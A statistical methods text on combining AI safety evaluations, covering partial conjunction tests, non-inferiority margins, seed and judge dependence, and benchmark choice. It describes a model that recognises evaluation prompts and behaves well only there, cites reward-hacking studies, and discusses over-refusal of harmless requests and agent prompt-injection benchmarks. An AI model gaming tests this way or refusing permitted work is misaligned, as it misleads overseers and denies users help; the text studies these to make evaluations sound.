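The standard test goes back to Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*. Owen was working on a study that tested 8,932 genes in 16 types of mouse tissue for changes in activity with age. Nobody knew whether a given gene would become more or less active, but a real effect would probably have the same direction in most tissues. Two-sided p-values ignore this agreement, so Owen used a method that Karl Pearson proposed in 1934. It combines the one-sided p-values for an increase, does the same for a decrease, and keeps the stronger result.

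For a partial conjunction test, the steps are:

1. Compute the p-value for "at least *r* improved" as usual.
2. Replace each setting's p-value with 1 minus itself, and compute the p-value for "at least *r* got worse".
3. Double the smaller of the two.

The doubling is necessary because the analyst runs two tests, and either can produce a false claim. With Fisher's test of the global null hypothesis, doubling makes the procedure only slightly conservative. Owen shows that if there are no effects at all, the false-claim rate is between α − α²/4 and α, so it is at least 4.9 percent when α is 5 percent. The rate is this close to α because the two tests almost never reject together, so their error rates nearly add up.

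An analyst who specified improvement in advance can make a false claim in only one direction, so should not double the p-value. For A, doubling would raise the p-value for "at least four" from 0.044 to 0.088 and lower the bound from four to three. The analyst still has to write down what counts as an improvement in each setting, since more refusals are good when requests are dangerous and bad when they are harmless. Doubling is appropriate when comparing two rival mitigations, when checking whether a scaffold changes safety in either direction, or when the analyst would have announced the opposite finding if the data had supported it.

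### When the doubling is unnecessary

Djordjilović and colleagues prove that the analyst can drop the doubling when using Bonferroni's function with *r* greater than (*n* + 1)/2. With six settings, this condition holds when *r* is four or more. The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed measurements with known standard errors.

The proof uses the fact that Bonferroni's version of the test counts settings. Let *t* be the z-score that a setting with no effect exceeds with probability α/(*n* − *r* + 1). The test supports improvement if at least *r* settings have z-scores of *t* or more, and harm if at least *r* have z-scores of −*t* or less. When *r* is more than half of *n*, the test can't support both, so the total false-claim rate is the sum of the false-claim rates for improvement and harm.

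The next step is to find the situation where this sum is largest. Djordjilović and colleagues show that it keeps growing as *r* − 1 of the effects become more and more positive while the others stay at zero. In the limit, those *r* − 1 settings always pass as improvements. Only *n* − *r* + 1 settings remain, which is fewer than *r*, so a false claim of harm is impossible. A false claim of improvement needs just one of the remaining settings to pass by luck, which has probability

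$$1-\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{n-r+1}\right)^{n-r+1}\le\ \alpha$$

By symmetry, the same holds if the large effects are negative. The situation in which one kind of false claim is most likely rules out the other kind, so no correction is needed.

When *r* is small, large effects can exist in both directions. Suppose *r* = 2 and *n* = 6, and one setting improved enormously while another got enormously worse. Neither direction has two effects, so the null hypothesis is true. But if any of the other four settings passes by chance in either direction, that direction has two passing settings and the test makes a false claim. Each of the four has a 2 percent chance of passing, so the false-claim rate without doubling is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent instead of 5.

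The condition on *r* is sufficient but not always necessary. Djordjilović and colleagues show that the test is also safe without doubling when *r* = 2 and *n* = 3, although *r* then only equals (*n* + 1)/2. With 20 studies and an alpha of 0.1, their counterexample breaks the guarantee for *r* from 2 to 7. It is not known whether the guarantee holds for 8, 9 or 10. The theorem also holds for the Šidák formula, but it is not known whether it holds for Simes' or Fisher's function.

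If *r* is not fixed in advance, the analyst can test increasing values of *r*, starting at the smallest that the theorem covers, as with the ordinary lower bound. This gives a lower bound on the number of effects in the more common direction. The analyst doesn't have to choose the sign beforehand either, because the chance of reporting the wrong sign is also at most alpha.

### A guard against harm in every setting

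None of these tests would stop a developer from adopting C. A common safeguard is to check whether results got significantly worse on any evaluation, but this is weak protection. With a standard error of 2 points, a true decline of 3 points is statistically significant only 44 percent of the time, and smaller evaluations are even less likely to detect it.

A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The analyst fixes a *margin* δ, the smallest decline that would be unacceptable, and takes as the null hypothesis that the mitigation worsens behaviour by δ or more. The test statistic is

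$$z=\frac{\text{measured improvement}+\delta}{SE}$$

and the setting passes if the one-sided p-value is at most alpha. This is the test for a minimum improvement with a negative minimum.

The partial conjunction framework covers this case because Bogomolov and Heller allow any threshold in each study's null hypothesis. The claim that no setting got worse by δ or more corresponds to *r* = *n* with every threshold set to −δ, and its p-value is the largest of the *n* individual p-values. Each setting can be tested at the full alpha, regardless of how many settings there are or how they depend on one another. If some setting did get worse by δ or more, the claim would be made only if that setting passed its own test, which happens with probability at most alpha.

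A developer can combine this with the count in a two-part rule:

1. The partial conjunction test rejects the null hypothesis for the chosen *r*.
2. Every setting passes the non-inferiority test with its own margin.

If the developer calls the mitigation a success only when both parts hold, each part can be tested at an alpha of 0.05. A false success can occur only if a part that is false passes its test, so its probability is at most 5 percent. A developer who also wants to report either part when the other fails should use 0.025 for each.

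The table applies the rule to the three mitigations with *r* = 4 and a margin of 3 points.

| | p-value for "at least 4 of 6" (Fisher) | Largest non-inferiority p-value | Smallest margin that every setting passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.044 | 0.02 | 2.3 points |
| B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 3.3 points |
| C | 0.002 | 0.93 | 9.3 points |

Only A passes both parts. C fails the second part by a wide margin. B fails it too, even though none of its measured results is negative, because a measurement of zero with a standard error of 2 points does not rule out a decline of 3. If B truly changed nothing in settings 2 to 6, it would need about five times as many prompts in each setting to have an 80 percent chance of passing in all five.

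This drawback will tempt developers to choose a generous margin, so they need to set the margin before seeing the results. The margin should also depend on the setting. An increase of two percentage points in wrongly refused recipe requests may be acceptable even if the same increase in help with weapons is not.

An evaluation on which the baseline already behaves well is of little use for the first part of the rule, showing improvement, but can be very useful for the second, ruling out harm. Suppose the model fails on 4 of 400 unrelated prompts both with and without the mitigation, which fixes two prompts and breaks two others. The failure rate does not improve, but the standard error of the difference is only about 0.5 percentage points, so the evaluation easily rules out a decline of 2 points. A developer who drops such evaluations from the count can still use them to check for harm.

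Judge errors are more dangerous in a non-inferiority test than in a test for improvement. A judge that misses half of the bad responses from both models halves the measured difference between them. This only reduces power in a test for improvement, but in a non-inferiority test it makes harm look smaller, so a true decline of 3 points appears as 1.5. With a margin of 3 and a standard error of 2, the setting would then pass 19 percent of the time instead of 5. If the judge's two error rates, *f* and *g*, are known and are the same for both models, multiplying the margin by 1 − *f* − *g* restores the 5 percent limit.

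### An upper bound on the count

To show that a mitigation failed to help in at least one setting, we need an upper bound on the number of settings it improved. The simplest way to get one is to run the partial conjunction test in the opposite direction. If we find that at least *s* settings did not improve, then at most *n* − *s* did. Using an alpha of 0.025 in each direction gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the number of improved settings.

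*Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) introduces a method that often gives a narrower interval when effects point in different directions. The method considers every possible pattern of which settings improved and which did not. With six settings there are 64 patterns, and exactly one is true.

1. For each pattern, find the settings whose measured direction contradicts it.
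2. Take the one-sided p-value of each contradicting result, double it, and combine these doubled values with Fisher's or another function.
3. Discard the pattern if the combined p-value is at most alpha.
4. Report the smallest and largest number of improved settings among the patterns that remain.

Doubling the p-value corrects for having looked at the direction first. If a setting has no effect and happens to show an improvement, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so twice that value behaves like an ordinary p-value. Testing multiple patterns requires no further correction, because only one pattern is true and only rejecting that one would be an error.

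For C, the method keeps only the pattern in which settings 1 to 4 improved and settings 5 and 6 did not. The table compares the two methods, both using Fisher's function.

| | Alpha split between directions | Heller and Solari's method |
|---|---|---|
| A, of 6 settings | 3 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| C, of 6 settings | 4 to 5 | exactly 4 |
| MIMICK, of 23 languages | 3 to 20 | 3 to 17 |

The upper limit of 17 for MIMICK is borderline, since the p-value for 17 is 0.0502. For A, where every result is favourable, doubling the p-values reduces power more than splitting alpha does. Both methods give A a weaker lower bound than the four settings it gets from an ordinary one-sided test. A developer who wants only a lower bound should therefore use the one-sided test.

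Heller and Solari apply their method to a trial of 1,260 breast cancer patients, which tested whether adding tamoxifen to chemotherapy kept more of them disease-free after three years. The trial divided patients into four subgroups by age and by the level of a hormone receptor. An earlier analysis tested whether the treatment helped some subgroups and harmed others, but its p-value was 0.09. Using their method, Heller and Solari conclude with 95 percent confidence that the treatment helped in at least one subgroup and at most three. They also identify patients aged 50 or over with high receptor levels as a subgroup that the treatment did not help. In data on 56 schools that tried a calendar with shorter, more frequent breaks, they find that achievement improved in at least 10 schools and at most 53.

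An upper bound below *n* on the number of settings that improved does not by itself prove harm, because the remaining settings may simply not have changed. Heller and Solari offer a stricter version that can establish harm, but its bounds are wider. For the 56 schools its upper limit is 56, so it does not establish harm in any of them.

It is also hard to show that a setting did not improve when the measured change is close to zero, because a tiny improvement would look the same. The interval for the number of settings B improved therefore runs from one to six, even though five of its six results are exactly zero. Choosing a minimum improvement in advance solves this problem. If only improvements of more than 5 points count, B's five zeros are each 2.5 standard errors below the threshold, and the interval narrows to exactly one setting. This is the result to report when a mitigation's benefit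 seems confined to a single evaluation.

Heller and Solari acknowledge that better results can lead to a weaker claim under this method, although its guarantee still holds. Suppose there are two settings, and the second has a p-value of 0.024. If the first shows a slight decline, an evaluator can conclude that at least one setting improved. If the first instead shows a slight improvement, with a p-value of 0.3, the evaluator must combine both results and can no longer draw that conclusion.

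The guarantee also requires independent settings, and Heller and Solari describe the general case of dependent p-values as an open problem. When evaluations share prompts or a judge, it is safer to split alpha and use Bonferroni's function in each direction. For C, this also gives exactly four.

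## When the evaluations share data, judges or a training run

Fisher's and Stouffer's functions assume that the p-values are independent. Each time we repeated the evaluations with fresh prompts and responses, chance would make some settings look better or worse than they are. The p-values are independent if knowing the chance error in one setting would not help us predict the errors in the others.

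Evaluations are independent when their errors are unrelated, even if the true effects are similar. If a mitigation improves all six settings, all six p-values will tend to be small, but this is not dependence because it comes from real effects rather than shared luck. Even benchmarks that measure the same trait can have independent errors.

Whether the errors are independent also depends on what we imagine repeating, and that depends on the claim.

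### One trained model or a training method

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a fixed checkpoint (a saved version of a model) with the mitigation behaves better than a fixed checkpoint without it. If the laboratory repeated its evaluations, only the prompts and responses would change. Evaluations therefore have independent errors if they have no prompts in common and their responses are sampled separately. Dror and colleagues similarly treat two datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other, so a benchmark and its French translation would not qualify.

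Often the laboratory wants to make a broader claim, that its training method improves behaviour. Repeating the experiment then includes repeating the training with a new random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. All evaluations of one trained model share the luck of that training run. (If the mitigation is an input filter or a system prompt, there is no training run and this problem does not arise.)

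Suppose a method has no effect on average, but the seed moves the rate of bad behaviour up or down in all six settings together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each setting also has a sampling error of 2 points, as for mitigation A. In any given setting, a p-value that allows only for sampling error will then fall below 0.05 in 12 percent of training runs. Stouffer's function will support "at least one of six" in 27 percent of runs, and Bonferroni's in 17 percent. Bonferroni's function works with dependent p-values if each one is valid, but these are too small because they leave out the variation between seeds. In most of these runs the narrower claim is true, because the checkpoint did come out safer than the baseline, but the laboratory would be wrong to credit the method.

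Published measurements of this luck vary a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on ordinary instruction data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each trained model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model and dataset gave a rate of 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. Part of that gap comes from randomness in the responses, but 9 points is more than twice A's average improvement. Fine-tuning raised the rate in every combination they tested, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

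The direction of an effect can change between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three runs with the same reward, which produced scores of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for how far the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Each score was statistically significant within its own run, so a study of only one of the models could have reported a significant effect in either direction. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the variant that helped most on average against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) cut misaligned behaviour by an average of 27.7 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and roughly a fifth of the runs made the behaviour worse.

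Large effects can be much bigger than this noise. *DACE* (2026) compares two methods of safety training with three seeds each. On one test of harmful requests, the average failure rates differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations across seeds were 1.6 and 0.7. On two measures of whether safety training makes a model less helpful, the differences between the methods were no larger than the noise.

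Seeds could also affect each evaluation separately, which would make the p-values too small but not dependent. The best evidence that evaluations share a seed's effect comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. That order accounted for about a fifth of the variance in how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse (95 percent interval 11 to 37 percent). Yet two models trained from the same base failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98 between their per-prompt failure rates. A correlation ignores any overall shift, so together these results suggest that some orders lower the failure rate on more or less every prompt, which would move the errors of several refusal tests together.

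Pretraining runs differ too. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 runs across five model sizes. Accuracy was mostly stable, apart from two outlying runs, but measures of gender bias varied widely. The researchers suspect that the bias tests were unreliable rather than that the models truly differed, so variation between seeds may not always reflect a difference in behaviour.

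Sampling more responses from one trained model does not measure how much results vary between training runs. *SHARD* (2026) resamples each response five times because retraining every model cost too much, and acknowledges that this is no substitute for retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each combination of model and dataset, and states that its error estimates cover the evaluation data but not the variation between training runs. This wording suits results from a single run.

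A claim about the method therefore needs several pairs of trained models, as in the earlier example with five pairs. Each setting's p-value is then valid, but the p-values are dependent because every setting uses the same pairs. If the mitigated model does better in all five pairs in every setting, each p-value is 0.03, which is enough to claim that the mitigation works in all six settings. The Bonferroni test for "at least one of six" needs a p-value of at most 0.0083, which requires at least seven pairs.

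A t-test can reach lower p-values with fewer pairs, but it assumes that the differences between runs are roughly normal and must estimate their spread from very little data. With three pairs, the average improvement must be 2.9 standard errors above zero to pass at 0.05, instead of the usual 1.6. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) more cautiously reports the range of its results across three seeds, because three values are too few for a stable estimate of how much runs vary. The rate of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points in those seeds.

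### Other links between evaluations

Even for two fixed checkpoints, evaluations can share prompts. SORRY-Bench, the set of unsafe requests that Fraser and colleagues used, combines and extends ten earlier benchmarks, so a developer who runs it alongside one of the ten may count some prompts twice. Two of the word-similarity datasets that Dror and colleagues counted separately are parts of a third. If two evaluations with *n*₁ and *n*₂ prompts share *s* of them, including the responses, and all prompts are equally noisy, the correlation between their errors is

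$$\rho=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Two evaluations of 400 prompts each that share 100 of them have a correlation of 0.25. Sampling new responses to the shared prompts lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it, because both evaluations still depend on which prompts the benchmark's designers happened to choose.

Evaluations can also share one set of baseline responses. Suppose a developer runs the baseline model once, then compares it with the mitigated model under three system prompts. If the baseline does badly by chance in that run, all three improvements will look too large. When the baseline and mitigated results are equally noisy, the correlation between any two of the comparisons is 0.5. Running the baseline separately for each comparison, on different prompts, removes this correlation.

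A shared judge is a slightly different case. *PolicyAlign* (2026), for example, uses one model to score four safety benchmarks. If that model systematically misclassifies some responses, such as by counting an apology as a refusal, it will make the same kind of mistake in every repetition of the experiment. The chance errors in the four benchmarks can still be independent, but all four results may be biased in the same direction, which is a worse problem than correlated chance errors.

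### How much dependence inflates the count

In the most extreme case, a developer takes one evaluation where the mitigation has no effect and enters it six times under different names. All six p-values are then the same number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For "at least four of six", the test discards three copies and combines the other three. Fisher's function treats these as three separate pieces of evidence, so a single p-value of 0.12 becomes a combined p-value of 0.048. The table shows how often each function produces a false claim at alpha 0.05.

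| False claim | Fisher | Stouffer | Simes | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 16% | 23% | 5% | 1.0% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 14% | 21% | 5% | 1.3% |
| At least 4 of 6 | 12% | 17% | 5% | 1.7% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 9% | 12% | 5% | 2.5% |
| All 6 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For the claim that all six settings improved, the test uses only the largest p-value. It combines nothing, so the copies do no damage.

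Much weaker links also matter. If the six settings have no effect and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, Stouffer's function supports "at least one" with probability

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+5\rho}}\right)$$

This is 9 percent for a correlation of 0.1, 12 percent for 0.2 and 19 percent for 0.5.

The inflation can be larger with more settings. Dror and colleagues repeated their simulation of two equally good algorithms on 100 datasets, this time with some dependence. The results were independent for 34 datasets, had correlations of 0.2 with one another for another 33, and had correlations of 0.5 for the last 33. The Fisher bound was now too high 23.4 percent of the time, and the Bonferroni bound 4.6 percent. Counting the p-values below 0.05 gave too high a number 94.3 percent of the time.

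They also analysed real results with this kind of overlap. Two algorithms that classify product reviews as positive or negative had been compared in 12 settings, but with only four sets of test reviews, each used three times. Ten of the 12 p-values were below 0.05, while the Bonferroni bound was six. Part of that gap seems to arise because the published p-values are two-sided, since one is 0.95 even though the newer algorithm scored slightly higher. Converting all 12 to one-sided p-values in favour of the newer algorithm raises the Bonferroni bound to ten. Allowing for dependence can therefore lower the count very little when most results are strong.

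### Tests that tolerate dependence

**Bonferroni's function** is valid under any dependence. If fewer than *r* settings truly improved, we can pick *m* = *n* − *r* + 1 settings that did not, which leaves *r* − 1 others. The test supports "at least *r*" only if at least *r* p-values are at or below alpha/*m*, so at least one of these must come from the *m* ineffective settings. Each ineffective setting has such a p-value with probability at most alpha/*m*. However the p-values are related, the probability that at least one of the *m* settings does is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most alpha.

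**The largest p-value** is used to test the claim that all *n* settings improved, and this test needs no assumption about dependence either, as in the non-inferiority rule. Positive dependence increases its power. If six evaluations each have 80 percent power, all six succeed 26 percent of the time when they are independent and about 48 percent of the time when the correlations between their errors are 0.5, because the errors then tend to fall in the same direction.

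**Simes' function** remains valid under positive dependence, usually defined as *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). PRDS requires that a higher p-value in any setting without an effect never makes high p-values elsewhere less likely. One-sided p-values from normally distributed results meet this condition if no correlation is negative. Simes' function can give a much higher lower bound than Bonferroni's when many settings have similar, moderate evidence. If all six p-values are 0.04, Simes' function gives 0.04 for every *r*, so the lower bound is six. Bonferroni's function gives 0.24 for "at least one", so the bound is zero. For A, both functions give a bound of two.

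Shared prompts and shared baseline responses usually cause positive correlations, but safety evaluations can also be negatively correlated. If a training run produces a very cautious model, it will do well on dangerous requests and badly on harmless ones that sound dangerous. A set of evaluations that includes both kinds may therefore fail the PRDS condition when the claim is about the training method. Bogomolov lists an alternative by Hommel that doesn't require this condition. It multiplies the Simes p-value by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.45 for six p-values.

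An analyst who knows the correlations can often do better by correcting Stouffer's function. Instead of dividing the sum of the z-scores by the square root of *m*, one divides it by the sum's true standard deviation, which is

$$\sqrt{m+m(m-1)\rho}$$

when all correlations equal ρ. If the errors in A's six settings had correlations of 0.5, this would give a p-value of 0.041 for "at least three" and 0.08 for "at least four". The bound would be three, compared with four if the settings were independent and two with Bonferroni's function. If the correlations are unequal, the analyst has to test every group of *m* settings and take the largest p-value, as with unequal weights. The correction also assumes that the errors are jointly normal. It suits overlapping prompts, where the developer can calculate the overlap, better than training luck, where three or four runs say little about correlations.

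*Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) discusses another option, the Cauchy combination. It converts each p-value into tan((0.5 − *p*)π), averages these numbers and compares the average with a standard Cauchy distribution. It is approximately valid for normally distributed results, whatever their correlations. It gives A a bound of three, but only just, with a p-value of 0.0496. The approximation is most accurate for much smaller p-values, so this is weak support for a third setting.

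### Screening many mitigations on linked evaluations

The paper's main contribution is e-Filter, a method for testing many hypotheses at once. It adapts AdaFilter, which drops unpromising candidates before the final test but needs independent studies. In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 20 percent, AdaFilter's actual rate was 26 percent when the studies had correlations of 0.4 and 71 percent when they had correlations of 0.8. When the studies shared a control group, as when evaluations use the same baseline responses, the rate was 38 percent.

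e-Filter uses *e-values*, which measure evidence on a different scale from p-values. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Dey and colleagues convert each candidate's Bonferroni partial conjunction p-value *S* into an e-value with the formula

$$e=\kappa S^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

and apply a filter like AdaFilter's on the new scale. The conversion makes the test stricter, which compensates for the dependence. With correlations of 0.8, e-Filter's false discovery rate was 11 percent, and it found 91 percent of the replicated effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to ordinary Bonferroni p-values, found 78 percent.

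These results come from genetics-style simulations in which 98 percent of the hypotheses had no effect in any study. When that share was 80 percent and the studies shared controls, the procedures based on ordinary partial conjunction p-values found more than e-Filter did. Candidate mitigations are probably closer to the second case, since developers rarely test ideas that have almost no chance of working anywhere. The proof for e-Filter also assumes that, within a study, p-values for different candidates are independent, and that the p-values follow a particular family of distributions. Testing mitigations on the same prompts would break the independence assumption, although the method still met its target in simulations with correlated candidates.

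e-Filter is of no use for a single mitigation. It then simply requires an e-value above 1/alpha, or 20. Even with the most favourable κ, the Bonferroni p-value would have to be below about 0.003 instead of 0.05, and A's bound would fall from two to one.

Laboratories considering such methods need to check which kind of dependence a guarantee covers. *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) gives a rule for combining reports from several institutions. The rule allows any dependence between the hypotheses but requires the institutions' data to be independent. A similar rule for mitigations would allow correlated results across different candidates but would still need independent evaluations.

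### Bias that every evaluation shares

All these remedies assume that each p-value is individually valid. If a bias makes the mitigated model look better than it is, even a useless mitigation will tend to get small p-values. Bogomolov and Heller describe this problem in observational medical studies, where a hidden difference between treated and untreated patients can look like an effect of the treatment. They point out that splitting one study at random does not help, because every part has the same bias. A developer who divides a benchmark of 2,400 unrelated prompts into six settings of 400 gets six independent p-values, but if the judge favours the mitigated model, all six are too small.

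The partial conjunction test remains useful if only a few settings are biased. It treats a biased setting like one that improved, so the lower bound counts settings that are improved, biased or both. If at most *b* settings are biased, subtracting *b* from the bound gives a valid lower bound on the number that truly improved, even if nobody knows which settings are biased. For example, if one of A's six evaluations may be badly flawed, the Fisher bound of four still supports an improvement in at least three. If *b* is at least as large as the bound, the result no longer supports an improvement in any setting.

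A judge shared across settings can bias the results in all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their accuracy varies with the model under test and the style of its responses, sometimes falling almost to chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged the labelled responses as harmful, so they were probably harder to judge than average. Still, a mitigation that changes a model's style could cause the same kind of shift in accuracy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that judges may favour responses from related models, which creates a conflict of interest when a model scores a safer version of itself.

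Using different judges in different settings limits the effect of a biased judge. If one judge scores three settings and another scores the other three, and only one of them is biased, then *b* is three, and a bound of four still means that at least one setting truly improved. Having two judges score every response and using the larger of the two p-values in each setting gives stronger protection, because that p-value is valid if either judge is unbiased. However, judges can share a weakness. Most of the 11 that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested preferred responses with an apology.

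Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. Suppose the baseline misbehaves in 30 percent of cases, both in evaluations and in real use. The mitigated model recognises a quarter of evaluation prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, but otherwise behaves like the baseline. Its measured rate of bad behaviour is 22.5 percent, 7.5 points below the baseline in every evaluation, although its behaviour in real use is no better. With a standard error of 2 points and six independent settings, the largest of the six p-values would be below 0.05 about 90 percent of the time, so the developer would usually conclude that all six settings improved.

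The comparison is biased towards the mitigated model when the mitigation makes good behaviour depend on signs of a test, perhaps because the training prompts looked like evaluation prompts. This bias would not arise if both models recognised tests equally often and reacted in the same way. Labelling responses by hand can reveal a judge's mistakes but not this bias, because the responses are safe and nobody can tell from them whether the model would have responded the same way outside a test.

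No combining function can correct for a bias that affects every setting. The only protection is to include evaluations without that bias or with different ones. Bogomolov and Heller give a medical example. Leukaemia was unusually common among both radiologists and atomic bomb survivors, and radiation is a more convincing explanation because the two groups differed in so many other ways. They also cite epidemiologists who recommend combining studies whose biases point in opposite directions.

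For a mitigation, one such pair might be a test of dangerous requests and a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the model becomes more cautious when it detects a test, the first result will improve and the second will worsen, so greater caution alone cannot explain an improvement in both. But a model that detects the purpose of each test could still do well on both. To rule that out, the developer needs at least some settings that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, such as unaltered requests from real users. If the bound for the whole set is four of six but none of the improvements appear in those settings, test detection remains a plausible explanation for all of them.

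## Whether the evaluations are comparable, and who chose them

A claim such as "at least four of six" depends on which six evaluations are on the list, even when every p-value is valid and independent of the others. The developer often chooses the evaluations and wants the mitigation to look good.

Averaging results requires them all to be on one scale, but counting the settings that improved only requires evidence about whether each one did. One evaluation can therefore report a percentage of bad responses and another a rating from 1 to 7. The drawback is that an analyst can combine any evaluations, including ones that are barely related or nearly identical.

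### How differently benchmarks define safety

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Just 38 percent base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues argue that safety is not a single concept, and that each benchmark should state which harm it measures.

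Evaluations with the same label may measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 benchmarks, reports that a "safety score" can measure whether a model withheld forbidden information, how well it met an equally weighted set of personalised safety criteria, or whether it followed medical ethics. Some benchmarks also report several scores from one test. NESSiE, for example, scores the same pairs of test cases for safety, helpfulness and both together. A developer could list these as three settings, although they come from one set of responses.

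The differences are at least as large among tests of agents, models that act through tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve models on four such benchmarks. In one, the user asks for something harmful. Two others hide malicious instructions in the data the agent reads, and the last sets performance targets that create an incentive to break rules. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so these four agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that a model that is safe on one benchmark is safe on the others.

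A count over such different benchmarks is informative because success on one does not guarantee success on another. The count can still miss a problem that none of the benchmarks measure. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so a mitigation that made an agent refuse every task could improve its score on all 24.

### Answer formats and scoring rules

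A setting has to be defined by more than the name of a benchmark, as Gringras showed in the study of scaffolds. The study used 2,617 test cases from four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of sycophancy questions, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. Besides map-reduce, it tested ReAct, in which the model reasons and calls simple tools in a loop, and a pipeline in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. After exclusions, there were 60,112 scored responses. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 percent.

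The overall loss of 7.3 points under map-reduce depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. The score fell by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, barely changed on sycophancy and rose by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. The same scaffold would have looked much less harmful with more refusal tests and fewer factual ones.

Results also depend on the model tested. Under map-reduce, the sycophancy scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved far in opposite directions, while those of the other three models changed by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. Applying the partial conjunction test to these published rates, with Bonferroni's function because the models answered the same questions, gives lower bounds of one model that improved and one that got worse. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and a list of settings should specify the model.

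A smaller experiment with five models used 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The percentages are shares of safe or correct answers. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so differences between the two versions reflect both the format and the scorer. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did best in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended version. On open-ended BBQ, the models failed less than 1 percent of the time, so a mitigation could improve the results very little.

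Comparing a baseline with a mitigated model is fair only if both answer in the same format. A mitigation that alters the prompt can change that format. For example, map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested regained 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA, and Llama 4 regained nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore have come from the missing options.

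Scoring rules can change conclusions too. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by keywords. Gringras later compared five exploratory findings under the keyword rule and a language-model judge, and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One measure of DeepSeek's refusals fell by 14.2 points under a scaffold when scored by keywords, but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge. Only a drop in wrongful refusals was similar under both, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge. A developer who can choose the scoring rule after seeing both results gets two chances at a significant p-value in every setting.

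### Several benchmarks, one trait

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, investigated how many different things a typical set of safety benchmarks measures. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. Item response theory is the statistical method behind many school and aptitude tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-takers are models, and the probability that model *m* gives the desired answer to question *j* is

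$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight abilities. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why the abilities rise and fall together, to the 134 models with complete data.

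Three factors explained 77 percent of the variance between models, compared with 47 percent for a single factor.

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all reward refusing harmful requests. It also covers OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, but with the opposite sign.
- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
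- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 across models. Both correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

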